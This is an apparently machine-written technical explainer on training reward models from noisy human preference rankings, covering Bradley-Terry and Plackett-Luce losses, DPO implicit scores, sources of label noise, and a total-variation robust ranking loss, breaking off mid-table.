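# Learning reward models from noisy human rankings: robust Plackett-Luce and distributionally robust losses

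## How does a set of human rankings become a reward model?

A reward model gives each response to a prompt a score meant to reflect how much people prefer it. Developers of large language models use reward models to turn a limited number of human judgements into a training signal for any response a language model might produce. These judgements are usually comparisons, because most people find it easier to put a few answers in order than to grade each one on an absolute scale. A statistical model of choice then links the orders to scores. Ordinary training treats every recorded order as correct, although human rankings contain mistakes and nearly random choices. Robust losses are training objectives designed to reduce the effect of wrong rankings. One proposal is to train against the worst ranking label within a set distance of the recorded one.

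*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI tuned GPT-3 to follow instructions, producing InstructGPT. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that human contractors had written. Contractors then ranked several model answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. In the last step, the language model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) shifted the language model towards higher-scoring answers. A penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned starting point limited over-optimisation, in which a language model's scores rise but its answers don't improve. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

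The InstructGPT reward model was a language model with 6 billion parameters. Ouyang and colleagues removed the final layer, which turns internal activations into words, and had the network output a single score for each answer instead. The labellers' rankings were the only supervision and didn't include correct scores, so the training loss had to relate the model's scores to the order of the answers.

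### Two responses: the Bradley-Terry model

Take two responses, A and B, to the same prompt, and write s(A) and s(B) for their scores. The Bradley-Terry model gives the chance that a person prefers A as the logistic function of the score difference:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 0.5 chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scored response's chance to 0.73, a lead of 2 to 0.88, and a lead of 4 to 0.98. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published this model in 1952, and the Elo rating system in chess uses the same curve on a different scale.

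The labeller's choices are known but the scores are not, so training adjusts the network to produce scores that make those choices probable. The loss for one comparison is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded winner. If the winner's score is 1 higher than the loser's, the loss is 0.31; if it is 2 higher, the loss is 0.13. Each training step pushes the winner's score up and the loser's score down in proportion to one minus the winner's predicted probability, so a pair has little further effect once the model confidently predicts the recorded winner.

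Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set the zero point separately, by shifting the scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero. A wider gap between two scores means a more confident prediction.

### Three or more: the Plackett-Luce model

The Plackett-Luce (PL) model extends Bradley-Terry to full rankings by treating a ranking as a sequence of choices. A person picks the best response from the whole list, then the best of those that remain, and so on until one is left. At each step, the probability of picking a response is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all remaining responses' scores (a softmax).

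Suppose a prompt has three responses, A, B and C, with scores 2, 1 and 0, and the labeller ranked them in that order. The exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.

| Stage | Still in play | Picked | Probability | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A | 7.39 / 11.11 = 0.665 | 0.408 |
| 2 | B, C | B | 2.72 / 3.72 = 0.731 | 0.313 |
| 3 | C | C | 1 | 0 |

Multiplying the stage probabilities gives the ranking a probability of 0.486. The loss is the negative logarithm of that product, about 0.72, which is also the sum of the last column. A model that gave all three responses the same score would assign equal probability to all six possible orders and have a loss of 1.79.

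For a list of K responses, let s₁ be the score of the response that the labeller put first, s₂ the score of the response in second place, and so on down to s_K. The probability of the recorded ranking is

P = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K)) × exp(s₂) / (exp(s₂) + … + exp(s_K)) × … × exp(s_K) / exp(s_K)

and the loss is the sum, over every place i in the ranking, of

log(exp(sᵢ) + … + exp(s_K)) − sᵢ

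With K = 2, the last factor equals 1, leaving exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)). Dividing top and bottom by exp(s₁) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(s₁ − s₂))), which is the Bradley-Terry model. Anything true of the PL loss for lists of every length is therefore also true of pairwise training. This loss is called the nominal loss because it takes the recorded label as given, while the robust losses allow for a wrong label.

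For the 2-1-0 list, the slope of the loss pushes A's score up with a strength of 0.33 and C's score down with a strength of 0.36 in one training step. B barely moves (0.02 upwards), because losing to A and beating C almost cancel. Training therefore keeps widening the gap between A and C even when the list is already in the correct order. Doubling the scores to 4, 2 and 0 lowers the loss from 0.72 to 0.27, and stretching them further lowers it towards zero. In practice, disagreement in the data stops the stretching, because labellers sometimes rank similar responses the other way round, and large gaps raise the loss on those reversed rankings.

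The Plackett-Luce model is named after the statistician Robin Plackett, who published his analysis of permutations in 1975, and the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who set out the underlying theory of choice in 1959. Fen Xia and colleagues brought the model's likelihood into machine learning in 2008, in work on learning to rank (the problem of ordering search results), where the loss is called ListMLE. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites Plackett and Xia as forerunners of the ranking losses now used for language models.

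The model's strongest assumption, which comes from Luce, is that the odds of picking A over B do not depend on what else is in the list. In the example those odds are 0.665 to 0.245, or 2.72 to 1, and they are the same when C is absent. This assumption is implausible when the list contains near-copies. Adding a close paraphrase of B, also with score 1, lowers the predicted chance that A comes first from 0.67 to 0.53. But a labeller who prefers A to B would presumably also prefer A to the paraphrase, so the true chance should hardly change. Samples from one language model are often this similar, so some of the misfit between a PL model and real rankings may come from the model rather than from careless labelling.

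### Splitting rankings into pairs, or keeping them whole

InstructGPT trained its reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of responses, not with the PL loss on whole rankings. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank four to nine responses at a time, mainly to collect comparisons faster. They then split each ranking into all its pairs, which gives six pairs for four responses and 36 for nine, and averaged the loss over those pairs. At first they shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, and the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data because each response appeared in several correlated pairs. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step stopped the overfitting. It also saved computation, because the network had to score each response only once. In cross-validation, reward models trained this way predicted the preferences of labellers whose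 data was held out of training with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for labellers in the training set.

Splitting the 2-1-0 list into pairs gives A over B, B over C and A over C, with losses of 0.31, 0.31 and 0.13. These add up to 0.75, close to the PL loss of 0.72, but the sum treats three linked judgements as independent. Independent comparisons can form a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no ranking can produce. At these scores, the pairwise model gives circular outcomes a combined probability of about 13%, while the PL model spreads all its probability over the six possible rankings.

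In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) compared training on whole rankings with training on the pairs within them. They assumed that the true reward is a linear function of known features and that labellers' rankings follow the PL model exactly. Under those conditions, both methods recover the true reward as the data grow, and training on whole rankings is asymptotically more efficient, meaning that with enough data its estimates vary less around the truth. For limited data, the error bound they proved for whole rankings worsens as lists get longer, while the bound for pairs has no such explicit penalty. They attribute this difference to a loose analysis. Because the efficiency result assumes that the PL model generated the rankings, it may not hold for lists in which a labeller put the wrong answer first.

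Good labels do not guarantee a good policy. In the same paper, Zhu and colleagues construct a decision problem with four actions in which the policy that picks the highest estimated reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it has. This happens because the data contain too little about some of the actions, so the estimates for those actions can be badly off. A loss that withstands wrong rankings does not address this lack of coverage.

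Starling-RM-7B-alpha, a reward model from November 2023, was trained on whole rankings. In its model card, Zhu, Frick and colleagues report that they started from Meta's Llama 2 7B chat model, replaced its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and trained it with the whole-ranking estimator from the theoretical paper. The rankings came from a dataset called Nectar, and GPT-4 rather than people produced them. Zhu, Frick and colleagues warn that the reward model probably shares GPT-4's preferences, including one for longer responses. The PL loss doesn't depend on who did the ranking, so the reward model learns a systematic bias like this as readily as a sound preference.

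### Explicit rewards and DPO scores

The letter s in the formulas has so far stood for the output of a separate reward model. It can also stand for something that a language model already contains. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov (2023) introduced, trains the language model on preference data directly, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning stage. It works because the usual RLHF objective, which rewards high scores and penalises distance from a reference model, has a known solution. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(reward / β), where β sets the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

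reward = β × log(policy probability / reference probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt

All the responses in a list answer the same prompt, so the last term is the same for each. Wu and colleagues point out that it cancels at every stage of the PL product, as it does in a Bradley-Terry difference. The remaining term, β times the log-ratio of policy to reference probability, is the implicit DPO score. These scores can replace s₁ to s_K in the PL loss without any other change.

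With β at 0.1, a response has an implicit score of 1 when it is about 22,000 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model. Over a response of 200 tokens (the word fragments that language models write in), this takes only a 5% rise in the probability of each token. A score of 0 means that training has not changed the response's probability.

Wu and colleagues describe earlier robust methods as mainly pairwise and DPO-style, and their own experiments on robust ranking losses also use implicit scores. The loss has the same form for explicit and implicit scores, and a wrong ranking pushes the scores in the same direction in both cases, but the networks that produce the scores differ. An explicit reward model learns one number per response, whereas an implicit score adds up a change in probability over every token, and training it also changes what the language model writes. So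 a gain in a DPO experiment is a good reason to try the same loss on an explicit reward model, but weaker evidence that it will work there.

### Comparing rankings, and distances between distributions

Researchers who test a ranking loss need to measure how well the order of a model's scores matches a reference ranking. Kendall's tau takes the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides the result by the total number of pairs (ties need a further convention). Tau is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for a complete reversal. Four responses make six pairs, so swapping two neighbours in an otherwise perfect ranking gives (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. A tau of 0.3 means that 65% of pairs are in the right order. Swapping the best two responses lowers tau as much as swapping the worst two, even though developers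 who use a reward model to pick the best answer care far more about the top of the ranking.

Robust training uses a different kind of distance, one between probability distributions. The total-variation (TV) distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, which equals the share of probability that must move to turn one into the other. Suppose one distribution gives the ranking A, B, C a probability of 1, while another gives it 0.9 and gives B, A, C the remaining 0.1. The probability of each ranking differs by 0.1, so the TV distance is half of 0.2, or 0.1.

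Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises a model's loss on the worst distribution within a set distance of the observed one. For example, if a dataset is half coding prompts and half chat prompts, and a model's average loss is 0.3 on coding and 0.7 on chat, ordinary training minimises the plain average, 0.50. DRO with a total variation (TV) limit of 0.1 allows the mix to shift as far as 40% coding and 60% chat, and minimises the loss on that harder mix, 0.54. The worst mix can change as the model improves on chat, so the algorithm has to keep recomputing it during training.

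The radius, written rho, is the limit on the distance. With a radius of zero, DRO is ordinary training, and a larger radius allows worse distributions. What the radius means depends on which distribution it surrounds. Wu and colleagues put it around a single ranking label. With a radius of 0.1 on the label A, B, C, at least 90% of the probability stays on that order, and the rest may go to any other order of the same three responses. This is called label-level robustness, and it protects against a wrong ranking of a given list. In the coding and chat example, the radius surrounds the dataset, so a radius of 0.1 lets up to a tenth of the total weight move from some prompts to others but leaves every recorded ranking unchanged. This is called dataset-level robustness, and it protects against a change in how often the prompts and comparisons occur. A radius that suits the dataset may not suit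 a ranking label.

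## What kinds of error do preference rankings contain, and what do they do to the loss?

Guarding against wrong ranking labels is worthwhile only if labels are often wrong in ways that ordinary training handles badly. Unreliable rankings come from four sources: near-ties, careless or biased annotators, real disagreement between people, and reward models or AI judges used in place of human annotators. The Plackett-Luce model allows for near-ties, because it predicts that people will often reverse the order of two responses of similar quality, but it fits the other three sources less well.

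### Where unreliable rankings come from

A near-tie is a pair of responses of almost equal quality, whose recorded order is close to random. Near-ties probably become more common as language models improve. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic's reward model predicted crowdworkers' choices less accurately when both responses had high scores. The paper notes that two good responses tend to have similar scores, but the model also had fewer high-scoring responses to train on.

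Carelessness can spoil a label even when one response is clearly better. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, treat labelling as two steps: the annotator forms a preference, and then something external, such as a distraction, may flip the label. If p is the chance of a given label without flips and ε is the chance of a flip, the label appears in the data with probability

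(1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p)

Xu and colleagues let ε differ from pair to pair and estimate it from response length, how hard the text is to predict (a proxy for reading difficulty) and the gap between the scores.

A biased annotator makes the same mistake repeatedly. Anthropic's crowdworkers, for example, often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. *One Goal, Many Challenges* (Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues, 2025) describes the observed labels as a mixture, in which most follow the preference that the developer wants to learn and the rest follow a bias, such as a liking for long answers. Suppose the wanted preference favours a short answer 60% of the time, the bias favours it 10% of the time, and a quarter of the labels follow the bias. The short answer then wins only 47.5% of comparisons, so a reward model learns the wrong order however much data it has. Random flips can't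 do this unless they affect more than half the labels.

In a real disagreement, by contrast, neither label is a mistake. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two cases. In the first, a user asks for a meeting at 10 AM and one reply changes it to 2 PM, so annotators should nearly always agree. In the second, one reply offers practical help and the other offers sympathy, and reasonable people can prefer either.

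*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured such splits in two datasets with several annotators per pair. Annotators preferred different responses in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. These figures exclude pairs for which every annotator reported a tie or a slight preference, so the splits aren't just near-ties. The researchers also coded samples of the divided pairs by hand to identify causes. Differing views on how long or detailed an answer should be contributed to 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Unclear prompts contributed to 20% and 22%, and flawed responses, whose faults annotators may miss or weigh differently, contributed to 14% and 24%. The coders agreed only moderately on the causes, so these shares are rough, but they suggest that much of what developers call noise is a difference in taste.

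An AI judge can agree with the average human rating more closely than individual people do. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers rated 900 responses from AI assistants, with about five ratings per response. OpenAI's o3 model agreed with the average human score at an alpha of 0.583, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Individual people agreed with the average of the other people at only 0.320. These were ratings of assistant behavior, and the results may differ for rankings. But a single judge applies the same biases to the whole dataset, such as GPT-4's preference for longer responses in the rankings behind Starling, and more labels from that judge will not average them out.

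### How often do annotators agree?

Two people choosing at random would agree on half of all comparisons, so raw agreement rates should be compared with 50%. HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, is one of the best-known preference datasets. Two smaller sources give context for its agreement rate. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers judged helpfulness and safety either separately or as one overall preference. In *MA-RLHF* (2024), three annotators compared new model outputs on the HH-RLHF task and on TL;DR, a summarisation task.

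| Comparisons | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers | about 63% |
| *Safe RLHF*, helpfulness only | Crowdworkers | 69.00% |
| *Safe RLHF*, safety only | Crowdworkers | 66.53% |
| *Safe RLHF*, one overall preference | Crowdworkers | 61.65% |
| *MA-RLHF*, new outputs on HH-RLHF | Three annotators | 72% |
| *MA-RLHF*, new outputs on TL;DR | Three annotators | 64% |

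Anthropic's researchers called their 63% poor compared with earlier OpenAI projects. It is low even though they kept only comparisons in which the crowdworker expressed more than the weakest available preference, which should have removed many near-ties. The *Safe RLHF* figures suggest that annotators disagree partly because the question makes them combine helpfulness and safety in one answer, and they weigh the two differently. The two *MA-RLHF* figures are each based on 50 samples, so the difference between them could easily be chance.

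For MultiPref and HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues report weighted kappas of 0.268 and 0.389 instead of comparable raw agreement rates. Weighted kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it penalizes larger disagreements more.

Agreement rates don't translate directly into error rates. If every pair had a correct answer and each person erred independently, 63% agreement would mean that each person was wrong about 25% of the time. But two careful annotators would also agree 63% of the time if every pair had a score gap of about 1.1 and they chose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Ordinary training could handle those labels without correction.

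### What does a 39% noise estimate measure?

A much-cited kind of estimate comes from Cleanlab, an open-source library that flags suspicious labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied it to five preference datasets.

| Dataset | Samples | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SHP | 355,456 | 47.77% |
| HH-RLHF | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| UltraFeedback | 97,816 | 6.09% |
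| HelpSteer | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 118,251 | 1.44% |

Cleanlab compares each label with a classifier's prediction. The user trains the classifier several times, holding back a different part of the data each time, so that every sample gets a prediction from a classifier that wasn't trained on it. Each label's threshold for a confident prediction is the average probability that the classifier gives that label on the samples that carry it. In outline, Cleanlab flags a sample when the classifier's probability for a different label passes that label's threshold. For example, if the threshold for "bad" is 0.58, Cleanlab flags a response labelled "good" when the classifier gives "bad" a probability of 0.65. The noise estimate is the fraction of samples flagged.

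A flag therefore means that a classifier's prediction differs from the annotator's label, and the prediction may be the one that is wrong. If the predictions were close to random on a balanced dataset, Cleanlab would flag about half the samples, which is roughly the figure for SHP. Cleanlab can also miss real errors. When annotators share a bias towards long answers, the classifier learns it too, so the biased labels aren't flagged. The low figure for UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, shows that the labels are predictable, but they could still be wrong.

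The 39% figure also can't be read as the share of HH-RLHF comparisons in which annotators preferred the wrong response. Pan and colleagues counted 321,600 samples, roughly twice the 162,000 or so comparisons described in Anthropic's paper, and their method scores one response at a time. The flagged samples are therefore probably single responses rather than pairs. An annotator may reject a good response because the alternative was even better, and a classifier that sees only the rejected response will flag that label as suspect. The three datasets with low estimates avoid this problem because they all have ratings for individual responses.

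### Which errors does the Plackett-Luce model already predict?

In the PL model, as in Bradley-Terry, a score gap of 0.2 between two responses gives a 45% chance that a labeller puts the lower-scored one ahead.

Ordinary training can tolerate swaps at that rate. In pairwise training, when the gap between two scores is 0.2, a label in the expected order pushes them apart with a strength of 0.45, and a swapped label pushes them together with a strength of 0.55. If 55 of 100 labels are in the expected order and 45 are swapped, the pushes cancel and the gap stays at 0.2. The scores are therefore reliable despite the noise in individual labels, provided the dataset has enough similar comparisons.

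Random flips are harder to absorb because they don't become rarer as the gap grows. With a gap of 4, the model predicts a swap only 1.8% of the time. If annotators also flip 10% of labels at random, the swap rate rises to 11.4% under the formula from Xu and colleagues, and the gap that best fits the data falls from 4 to 2.05. A gap of 0.2 shrinks only to 0.16. At this flip rate, no fitted gap can exceed 2.2, however much better one response is. The responses keep their order, but the reward model understates the clearest differences, which weakens the signal for reinforcement learning. With limited data, a large network can also memorise individual flipped labels.

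A reward model fits disagreement between annotators as a near-tie. If 60% of them prefer A, a reward gap of 0.41 fits the data exactly, even though each annotator may have a strong opinion. This requires training on every annotator's label. Developers often keep only the majority vote, which discards the other 40% of labels and lets the gap keep growing. However, training on all the labels may not be enough in practice. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models both ways, and both kinds favoured one response about as strongly on divided pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed.

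A reward model can be well calibrated even when some of its labels are wrong. When Anthropic's researchers compared their reward model's accuracy at each score gap with the logistic curve, the model trained only on helpfulness data matched the curve closely. The held-out labels came from the same crowdworkers as the training labels, so the match shows that the model had learned how often those workers would choose each response, including by mistake.

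### What does one wrong ranking do to the scores?

The earlier list has items A, B and C with scores 2, 1 and 0, and we assume that A, B, C is the correct order. The table shows the nominal loss for five recorded rankings and how each ranking pushes the scores in one training step.

| Recorded ranking | Error | Loss | Push on A | Push on B | Push on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | None | 0.72 | +0.33 | +0.02 | −0.36 |
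| B, A, C | Top two swapped | 1.53 | −0.55 | +0.76 | −0.21 |
| A, C, B | Bottom two swapped | 1.72 | +0.33 | −0.98 | +0.64 |
| C, A, B | Worst promoted to first | 2.72 | −0.40 | −0.51 | +0.91 |
| B, C, A | Best moved to last | 3.53 | −1.55 | +0.76 | +0.79 |

These pushes add up over the stages of the ranking. At each stage, the recorded pick's score rises by one minus its predicted probability, and every other remaining response's score falls by its own predicted probability. The model gave C a 9% chance of coming first, so when C is the false winner, its score rises by 0.91, while A's falls by 0.67 and B's by 0.24. C then leaves the list, so no later stage can lower its score. The second stage correctly puts A ahead of B, which raises A's score by 0.27 and lowers B's by another 0.27.

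Wu and colleagues attribute the harm from false winners to the dominance of early choices in the likelihood. The table supports this only in part. Swapping the bottom two responses raises the loss more than swapping the top two, although the score gap is 1 in both cases. Moving the best response, A, to last place raises the loss more than moving the worst to first, because A is then passed over at both stages.

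A false winner does the most harm when a developer uses the reward model to pick the best response. If the model learned the order C, A, B, the developer would get the worst of the three. The order B, C, A would give the second best, despite its higher loss.

### Are longer rankings less reliable?

A longer ranking is more likely to contain at least one mistake, even if people judge each pair just as accurately. With a score gap of 1 between neighbours, the probability of the correct order under the Plackett-Luce model falls from 49% for three responses to 31% for four, while the chance of reversing any two given neighbours stays at 27%. Extra responses from the same language model may also score close to existing ones, creating more near-ties.

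People may also become less careful when ranking longer lists, but the evidence is indirect. Wu and colleagues had a reward model rank either two or four responses per prompt and trained language models on the rankings without any robust correction. GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. Moving from two responses to four lowered the win rate from 7.8% to 5.9% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and from 25.0% to 23.8% for one with 8 billion. Wu and colleagues suggest that the longer lists introduced finer-grained ranking noise. But the differences are small, the experiment measured the trained models rather than the accuracy of the rankings, and human labellers might get tired in a way that a reward model doesn't.

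### Two artificial errors for experiments

Researchers rarely know which human rankings are wrong, so they often add errors to the training rankings and test on unaltered ones. Wu and colleagues define two ways to corrupt lists of four responses from UltraFeedback, and the noise level is the share of training rankings they corrupt.

**Near-tie corruption** swaps the two neighbouring responses with the closest annotation scores, which gives a ranking with a Kendall's tau of 0.67 to the original. At a noise level of 0.4, the swaps occur about as often as the PL model predicts for a reward gap of 0.4, so ordinary training should cope fairly well. At 1.0, the closest pair is reversed in every list, so the error is consistent rather than random. The closest pair may also differ clearly in quality. For example, if the annotation scores are 9, 7, 4 and 1, the corruption swaps the responses that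 scored 9 and 7.

**Top-rank corruption** moves a lower-ranked response to first place, but the definition doesn't specify which one. Promoting the second response reverses one pair, as a near-tie swap does, while promoting the fourth reverses three and lowers tau to 0. Human labellers who pick a false winner usually have a reason, such as its length or confident tone, and a reward model can learn to favour the same trait on new prompts. Top-rank corruption doesn't simulate these biases, so it may understate the harm they cause. A noise level of 1.0 puts a false winner in every list, which is far more severe than ordinary carelessness.

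Neither corruption represents people with different tastes or moves the best response straight to last place, the error that raises the loss more in the three-response example. The rankings treated as clean come from GPT-4's scores, so a method that recovers them learns GPT-4's preferences, including any biases.

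## How does the total-variation robust Plackett-Luce loss work?

The nominal loss treats every recorded ranking as correct. Wu and colleagues replace it with a loss that gives limited weight to the possibility that each label is wrong in the most damaging way. The formula is short and quick to compute. The loss mainly restrains a model that already agrees with a label, and does little to protect a model when a label contradicts it.

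### A ball around one ranking label

A list of K responses has K! possible rankings, so four responses have 24. Wu and colleagues treat a label as a point mass, a probability distribution over these rankings that gives the recorded ranking probability 1 and every other ranking probability 0. They then consider every distribution within a total-variation distance ρ of that point mass. This set is called a ball of radius ρ.

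Suppose a distribution gives the recorded ranking a probability p. That ranking has lost 1 − p, and the other rankings have gained 1 − p between them, so the TV distance is

½ × [(1 − p) + (1 − p)] = 1 − p

A distribution therefore belongs to the ball whenever it puts probability at least 1 − ρ on the recorded ranking. TV distance depends only on how much probability moves, so moving a given amount to a ranking that swaps two nearly tied items counts the same as moving it to the fully reversed ranking.

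The radius ρ can represent a developer's belief about how often labels are wrong. If each label has at most a 10% chance of being wrong, the expected loss on the correct rankings is no higher than the robust loss at ρ = 0.1, whatever form the errors take. But rankings often contain at least one mistake. Under the Plackett-Luce model, a labeller shown items A, B and C with scores of 2, 1 and 0 ranks them in that order only 49% of the time, so a ball that covered this ordinary variation would need a radius of 0.51. Wu and colleagues mostly use radii of 0.1 or less and describe the correction as a conservative regulariser, a term that discourages extreme fits. That description suits small radii better than the idea that the ball contains all plausible labels.

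### From the ball to a formula

Write L(recorded) for the nominal loss of the recorded ranking and L(worst) for the largest PL loss that any ranking of the list can have. Suppose a distribution in the ball moves a probability ε away from the recorded ranking, where ε is at most ρ. The expected loss is highest when all of ε goes to the worst ranking, which gives

(1 − ε) × L(recorded) + ε × L(worst) = L(recorded) + ε × (L(worst) − L(recorded))

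The difference in brackets can't be negative, because the recorded ranking is one of the candidates for the worst. Increasing ε therefore never lowers the expected loss, and the maximum comes at ε = ρ:

**robust loss = (1 − ρ) × L(recorded) + ρ × L(worst)**

For the list with scores 2, 1 and 0 and the recorded ranking A, B, C, the nominal loss is 0.72. The worst ranking is C, B, A, with a loss of 3.72. At ρ = 0.1 the robust loss is 0.9 × 0.72 + 0.1 × 3.72, or 1.02. Splitting the moved 0.1 of probability evenly between the rankings C, B, A and B, A, C would give a loss of only 0.91.

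The same reasoning works for labels that start out spread over several outcomes. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) gives the rule for small radii: the worst case takes probability from the outcome with the lowest loss and gives it to the outcome with the highest. With a point mass, all the probability has to come from the recorded ranking. (That work defines the radius without the factor of one half, so its 0.2 moves the same amount of probability as 0.1 here.)

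### Why the worst ranking is the reversed one

Finding L(worst) by brute force would be slow. InstructGPT's labellers ranked up to nine responses at a time, and nine responses have 362,880 possible rankings. Wu and colleagues prove that the worst ranking always lists the responses from the lowest current score to the highest, so no search is necessary.

The PL loss adds up one logarithm for each place in the ranking, then subtracts all the scores. Each logarithm is the log of the sum of the exponentiated scores for the response in that place and every response below it. The total of the scores is the same for any ranking, so only the logarithms depend on the order.

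Now take any ranking in which a response with score a sits directly above one with a lower score b. Let R be the sum of the exponentials of everything below both. Swapping the two leaves almost every logarithm alone. Those for higher places include both responses before and after the swap, and so does the one for the upper of the two places. Those for lower places include neither. Only the logarithm for the lower of the two places changes, from log(exp(b) + R) to log(exp(a) + R), so the loss rises by

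log(exp(a) + R) − log(exp(b) + R)

This is positive because a is greater than b. Repeating these swaps turns any ranking into ascending order, and each swap raises the loss, so the ascending order has the largest loss. If two scores are equal, swapping them doesn't change the loss, so either order works.

For the 2-1-0 list, the swaps can take the order from ABC to BAC, then BCA, and finally CBA, with losses of 0.72, 1.53, 3.53 and 3.72. By the swap formula, reversing the bottom two responses raises the loss more than reversing the top two when both gaps are 1. Nothing lies below the bottom pair, so R is zero and the loss rises by the full gap. C lies below the top pair, so R is 1 and the loss rises by only 0.81.

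A high PL loss means a low probability, so the worst ranking is also the one to which the model gives the lowest probability (2.4% for C, B, A in the example). This fact was already familiar in learning to rank, and *Basic concepts in machine learning* (2024), a blog post on the subject, calls it easy to show. Wu and colleagues' contribution is to use it to make the robust loss tractable.

### The algorithm

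For each list in a training batch:

1. Compute the current score of each response.
2. Sort the responses from the lowest score to the highest.
3. Compute the PL loss of the recorded ranking and the PL loss of the sorted one.
4. Add them with weights 1 − ρ and ρ.

Sorting takes on the order of K log K operations. The network still scores each response only once, and for a large network this scoring is nearly all of the computation. The sort has to be repeated at every training step because the scores keep changing.

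To find the gradient, the training code holds the sorted order fixed and differentiates the two losses as usual. The loss has a kink only at ties, where several rankings are equally bad, and Wu and colleagues show that the slope from any of the tied rankings is a valid choice there. Ties can occur when a language model generates the same response twice. They also occur at the start of most DPO training, because the policy usually starts equal to the reference model, so every score is zero and all rankings tie. On that first step, the upward push on A's score under the label A, B, C is 0.67 if the sort returns A, B, C, and 0.52 if it returns C, B, A. This difference disappears once the scores separate.

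### Two responses: smoothing on one side only

Suppose the label puts A ahead of B, and let g be A's score minus B's. The loss for the opposite order is log(1 + exp(g)), which exceeds the loss for the recorded order by exactly g. The robust loss then reduces to

log(1 + exp(−g)) + ρ × max(g, 0)

When g is positive, the model ranks A and B in the same order as the label. The loss is then the same as training on a label that gives A a 1 − ρ chance of winning and B a ρ chance. This is label smoothing, a common way of softening classification labels. Conventions for measuring the smoothing differ. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) defines the smoothing strength α as the total probability spread evenly over all classes, including the true one, so with two classes α is twice ρ.

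When g is negative, the recorded order runs from the lower score to the higher, the reverse of the model's ranking. That order is already the worst ranking, so the correction is zero and the nominal loss applies in full.

The table shows how strongly one training step pushes the two scores apart in the direction of the label when ρ = 0.1.

| Score gap g | Nominal push | Robust push |
|---|---|---|
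| −2 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.08 |

The robust loss stops pushing the scores apart at a gap of 2.2, where the model gives the recorded order a probability of 0.9, whereas the nominal loss keeps pushing. Beyond that gap, the robust loss pulls the scores back together. In general, the gap settles at log((1 − ρ)/ρ), where ρ is the radius, and a radius of 0.5 or more leaves no gap.

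This one-sided behaviour appeared earlier in work on classification. In *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, Goibert and Dohmatob (2019) put the same TV ball around the label of an image to make classifiers harder to fool with slightly altered inputs. The worst case moves probability to the class with the lowest score, which adds a penalty on the gap between the labelled class's score and that lowest score. In their two-class example, the loss is likewise smoothed when the classifier agrees with the label and plain when it doesn't. Wu and colleagues' loss amounts to the same construction with each of the K! rankings treated as a class, and sorting finds the lowest-scoring ranking without listing them all.

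The correction is one-sided because a point mass already gives the recorded order probability 1, which cannot rise. *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (Li, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) instead uses a nominal label that gives both orders some probability. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer A and the radius is 0.1. The worst-case share preferring A is 70% when the model scores A higher, and 90% when it scores B higher. The added term becomes ρ × |g|, the radius times the size of the score gap, which pulls the scores together whichever response leads. If the model wrongly scores B ahead by 1, the gradient towards A grows from 0.53 to 0.63. The paper keeps the radius below the probability of the less likely order, so the nominal probability can always move by the full radius in either direction.

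The two formulations also produce different score gaps. For the 80% preference, the nominal gap is 1.39, and Li and colleagues' loss reduces it to 0.85. Training with Wu and colleagues' loss on 80 labels that favour A and 20 that favour B gives a gap of 0.94, because the 20 minority labels contradict the fitted scores and so receive no correction.

### What the correction does to longer lists

With three or more responses, the model and the label can partly agree. The next table keeps the scores at 2, 1 and 0 and shows three possible labels. Each cell gives the nominal value, then the robust value at ρ = 0.1.

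| Recorded ranking | Loss | Push on A | Push on B | Push on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.72 → 1.02 | +0.33 → +0.16 | +0.02 → +0.07 | −0.36 → −0.23 |
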